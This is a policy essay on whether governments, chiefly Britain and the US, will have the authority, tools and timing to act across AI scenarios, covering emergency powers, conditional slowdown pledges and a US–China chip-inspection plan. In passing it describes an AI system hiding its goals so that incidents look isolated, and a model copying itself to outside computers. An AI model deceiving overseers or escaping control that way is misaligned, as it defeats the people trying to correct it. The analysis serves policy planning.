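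Convergence Analysis observes that "a rigid parameter for one actor might be a lever for another", where a parameter is a feature of the world that can differ between scenarios. For example, the American government can change its export rules for AI chips, but a British minister has to take them as given. The remark is an aside about how to build scenarios, but it also matters for choosing policies, because two governments can agree on every scenario and still need different plans.

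The invented scores for regulating AI models can show how much authority matters. The staged policy scored 7 in both slower futures and −4 in a take-off, or 0 if the government switched to strict rules after a warning. Suppose an adviser gives these futures probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent. Leaving false alarms aside, the staged policy with a switch has an expected value of 3.5, compared with 2.7 for imposing strict rules now. But if *q* is the probability that the government will have the authority to switch when the warning comes, the expected value is

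0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × (−4) = 1.5 + 2*q*

This is higher than 2.7 only if *q* is above 60 per cent, so a government that doubts it will have the power later has a reason to act while it can.

Planners can easily overlook a lack of authority that occurs only in the worst scenario. A plan that a government can carry out in four scenarios out of five may look sound, even if failure would do the most harm in the fifth.

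The Government Office for Science addresses part of the same problem by distinguishing what Britain controls from what it can only influence. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need to know, well before a model crosses a dangerous threshold, who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. They point out that a company's if-then commitments trigger only the company's own measures. The state's part, which they summarise as "verify, compel, receive, act", remains unspecified.

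### Four ways to lack authority

A government may have no legal power to act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the one-page document imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not specify what an auditor must test. If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the accord gives no official the power to intervene. In June, Trump ordered a scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility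 Accord* (2026) describes that as voluntary too.

A government can also have legal power without the means to use it. California's law on reporting AI incidents took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such laws presume whoever receives a report can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. In their small pilot, 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated would generally need preparation before a crisis. They also found no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a developer's threshold. A regulator could therefore have a clear right to act once a model crosses the threshold but be unable to show that it has.

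Sometimes the power exists but several bodies share it. In Britain, the Cabinet Office led the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, a review of the country's 23 emergency response capabilities, with support from the Government Office for Science. But Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which capabilities departments collectively need for an AI crisis. In the United States, the Commerce Department restricts chip exports, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been explaining the AI talks with China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he played down differences he had earlier voiced between the Treasury and the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions. A plan to relax the restrictions in return for Chinese cooperation would need the two departments to act together.

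Finally, power may pass to someone else before the scenario arrives. In the British Take-Off scenario, the decisive advance comes in 2029. Trump's term ends in January of that year, and Britain must hold a general election by August. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That assurance is a weak basis for a plan about 2029 because it depends on both men staying in power. Congress will change sooner, in January 2027, after midterms in which Trump's party suffered losses. The new members take their seats about a month before his Super Intelligence Force is due to report.

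### Britain's authority in its own five scenarios

The Government Office for Science does not match its scenarios with actions or say who could take them. The entries below are illustrative judgements based on its scenario descriptions, and each shows only one or two of the actions that scenario might call for.

| Scenario | Action it calls for | Who can take it | What the UK can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
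| Slow Burn | Protect elections from AI-generated falsehoods, and help displaced junior workers | The UK government, with online platforms | Set election rules and pay for retraining |
| Open Frontier | Limit the release of dangerous models, and defend against those already circulating | Developers and governments in the US, China and Europe control release, and each country defends itself | Strengthen its own networks and choose which models public bodies use |
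| Augmented Growth | Check that countries follow shared safety standards | Governments that can inspect one another's AI projects | Enforce the standards at home and develop ways to check compliance |
| Transformation Economy | Replace lost income tax, and secure access to the leading AI systems | The UK sets its own taxes, but two American companies and the US government control access | Reform taxes and welfare, and make it easier to build data centres |
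| Take-Off | Restrain the leading AI system and remove it from critical infrastructure | The American public-private partnership controls the system, and each country controls its own infrastructure | Keep the system out of British infrastructure and prepare to run vital services without it |

Britain has the most control in Slow Burn, although hostile states would still try to influence its voters. It tends to have less control in scenarios where AI is more capable, but Open Frontier is an exception. Progress slows in that scenario too, yet Western regulations have little effect on the leading Chinese systems. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that slow AI progress would leave them in control.

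In the Transformation Economy scenario, Parliament can still tax whatever it likes, but it has less to tax because most of the profits from AI arise abroad. Trade imbalances have also weakened Britain's position in negotiations.

What Britain can do alone also depends on when it acts. In 2026 it could fairly cheaply require water and electricity companies to keep a way of operating without AI. By 2029 those companies might depend on the leading AI system and have lost the staff who knew how to manage without it. A minister would still have the same legal power, but using it would put water or electricity supplies at risk. A department could add the table's last two columns to its own stress tests, along with the latest date each action could start.

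### Powers granted in advance

Parliament could remove one cause of delay by granting emergency powers in advance, to take effect only when a set condition is met. For example, a law could let a minister order British data centres to stop running a model once the testing institute had certified that it had copied itself to outside computers. In the earlier take-off example, parliament did not pass emergency powers until the following year, so such a law would have saved many months.

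But the order would bind only data centres in Britain, and in Take-Off the leading system is under American control. The trigger might also fail. The Government Office for Science describes a system that hides its goals so well that each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. If the law required proof that people had lost control, the minister might never be able to use it. A trigger based on a series of unexplained incidents would be easier to meet but also easier to abuse.

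The democratic objection to granting emergency powers in advance is that parliament cannot know which government will use them or in what circumstances. Such powers can also outlast their purpose. Every year for more than four decades, American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

AI makes this objection stronger. The crises that Mengesha and colleagues studied include cases where people authorised to use the AI system concentrate power. A government with standing powers to take over AI companies could cause such a crisis while preparing for another. In Take-Off, the partnership between the American state and its leading companies holds extreme power, so state control would not necessarily make the outcome safe.

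But a government that is refused powers in advance may demand them during the crisis, when members of parliament have days to read the bill and are afraid to oppose it. Limits on those powers are easier to write beforehand. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, emergency regulations expire after 30 days at most, and within seven days of being put before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can make new regulations, but must return to Parliament each time.

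The objection seems decisive against broad powers, such as a right to run AI companies whenever a minister decides that a take-off has begun. It is much weaker against a power to stop one model in one data centre for 30 days. Even for this narrower power, a body independent of the minister should certify that the conditions for using it have been met. This would delay the response somewhat in an emergency, but without it a minister who wanted the power could declare that the conditions had been met.

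### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that cannot control its competitors can promise to slow down if they also slow down. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once contained a pledge to pause, but now makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify.

Conditional promises to slow down can all be sincere and still achieve nothing. Suppose three companies lead the field. The first will slow down if both of the others do, while the second and third each need only one other company to slow down. All three would prefer a slowdown to a race, but none moves because each is waiting for another. If the third company drops its condition and slows down, the second will follow, and then the first. A law that bound all three at once would have the same effect without any of them having to risk going first. Each company would also need a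 way to monitor its rivals' data centres to know whether its condition had been met.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. It is unsurprising that they promised this part, since a company can invite evaluators without anyone else's agreement. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A promise that required every leading company to slow down would therefore have had no effect.

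Companies may also need legal permission to slow down together, since competition authorities are suspicious of rivals that agree to limit output. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable because a slowdown would benefit whichever company was ahead. A government could require the slowdown, or approve an agreement with published terms and an end date.

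The companies committed to less in the White House accord. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and none promised to slow down in any scenario. The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the administration's task force met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

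These dates are an improvement because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The accord still has no penalty for missing a date, but existing law might supply one. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in late October to consider how existing laws could apply to AI, as Baker Botts explains. A company that advertised controls it didn't have might be deceiving its customers, so a voluntary promise could gain some legal force once the company made it publicly. Liability for past conduct is a poor remedy in a take-off, though, because the harm could come long before a judgment.

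### An agreement with China on paper

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which relies on an agreement between states. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, describes it as a wish list rather than a prediction. The plan starts from a world like that of *AI 2027* and continues year by year to 2040. The United States makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them. The central choice is to set up a joint system with China for regulating AI. The project thinks China could plausibly accept, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

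Neither country trusts the other, so the system has to work even if both try to cheat. The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They would then find the existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

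If inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of a country's chips, those hidden chips would need about 67 months, or five and a half years, to complete a training run that would take all of the country's chips one month. If inspectors missed 5 per cent, the hidden chips would need 20 months. Better training methods would shorten both times. The project calculates that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but this depends heavily on how many chips the inspectors miss.

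The agreement also has to last. According to the post, the START nuclear treaties held for decades but lapsed in 2026 after a suspension over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Three American presidential elections fall between now and 2040. If each had an 80 per cent chance of producing a president who kept the agreement, the agreement would have only about an even chance of surviving all three. The AI Futures Project accepts that agreements decay, so it wants the two countries to achieve what they need within a decade or two.

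Plan A assumes that America can choose its own decisions but can only influence China's. That makes it more realistic about China than many proposals are, but a president doesn't control all American decisions either. Congress, the courts, the companies and the next president could each block part of the plan. The post acknowledges that it assumes America will act wisely, and presents the plan as a minimum standard, so that people can ask whether a politician's own proposal would lead to a better outcome. Plan A serves that purpose well, but it is less useful to an official who has to prepare for Washington not wanting an agreement or Beijing refusing one.

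### The agreement with China so far

The actual talks are much more modest. Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

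The channel could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's loss-of-control games, where players could not tell whether China or a rogue AI had attacked. It is easy to set up, because each government can run its own end without inspecting the other's laboratories. But each government will learn only what the other chooses to report, and in a crisis, when trust matters most, it may doubt the other's denial of an attack.

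The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that neither country would launch a major military operation without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese version, in which Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Each leader commands his own forces, so he has the authority to keep the military promise. Neither version includes a way for one side to tell if the other broke it. A promise about military operations also does not affect how companies train their models.

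Other decisions that month made a wider agreement less likely. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. In his speech at the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed and would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. If he meant it, a joint regulator like Plan A's is impossible while he is in office. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that analysts saw few concrete American gains from the year's three summits. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

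Washington could still offer to ease the chip limits as part of an agreement, but the value of that offer may not last. Bessent said China was ordering few of the best American chips it could legally buy because it was building its own supply. He thinks the Chinese are many years behind. If they catch up sooner, the offer will have lost its value by the time a president wants to trade it for inspections.

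### Staying within one's own control, or extending it

Those who carry out a plan can avoid depending on others by including only actions they control in every scenario. Britain, for example, would concentrate on the last column of the table. Nobody in Washington or Beijing could veto such a plan, and much of it would be useful in several futures. But the plan would mostly limit damage. Britain could keep the leading AI system out of its own power stations and still suffer if the system attacked them from outside. Officials who judge a plan by whether they can carry it out may also stop working on the dangers that matter most.

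Governments can instead spend money now to keep some influence later, for example by building testing expertise that other countries want. Mengesha and colleagues advise governments to check their outside contacts before a crisis. In support, they cite Chatham House research on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, which found that governments built their response networks during these crises rather than before them.

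Influence of this kind lasts only while others have a reason to grant it. American officials might value a British institute's tests in 2027 but not in 2029. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for early access may also hesitate to criticise that company. Data centres on British soil would give the government firmer control, because it would have legal power over them even if relations worsened. In Transformation Economy, high energy prices and planning constraints keep Britain short of data centres, and the government can act on both.

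Technology for monitoring data centres may be an even better investment. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it would take one to two years to develop, and a government could start before there is an agreement. In Augmented Growth, Britain could use the technology to help its allies check who was complying with their shared standards, and if the United States and China ever wanted a bargain, they would not have to wait for the equipment. The technology would help much less in Open Frontier, where dangerous models run on unmonitored computers.
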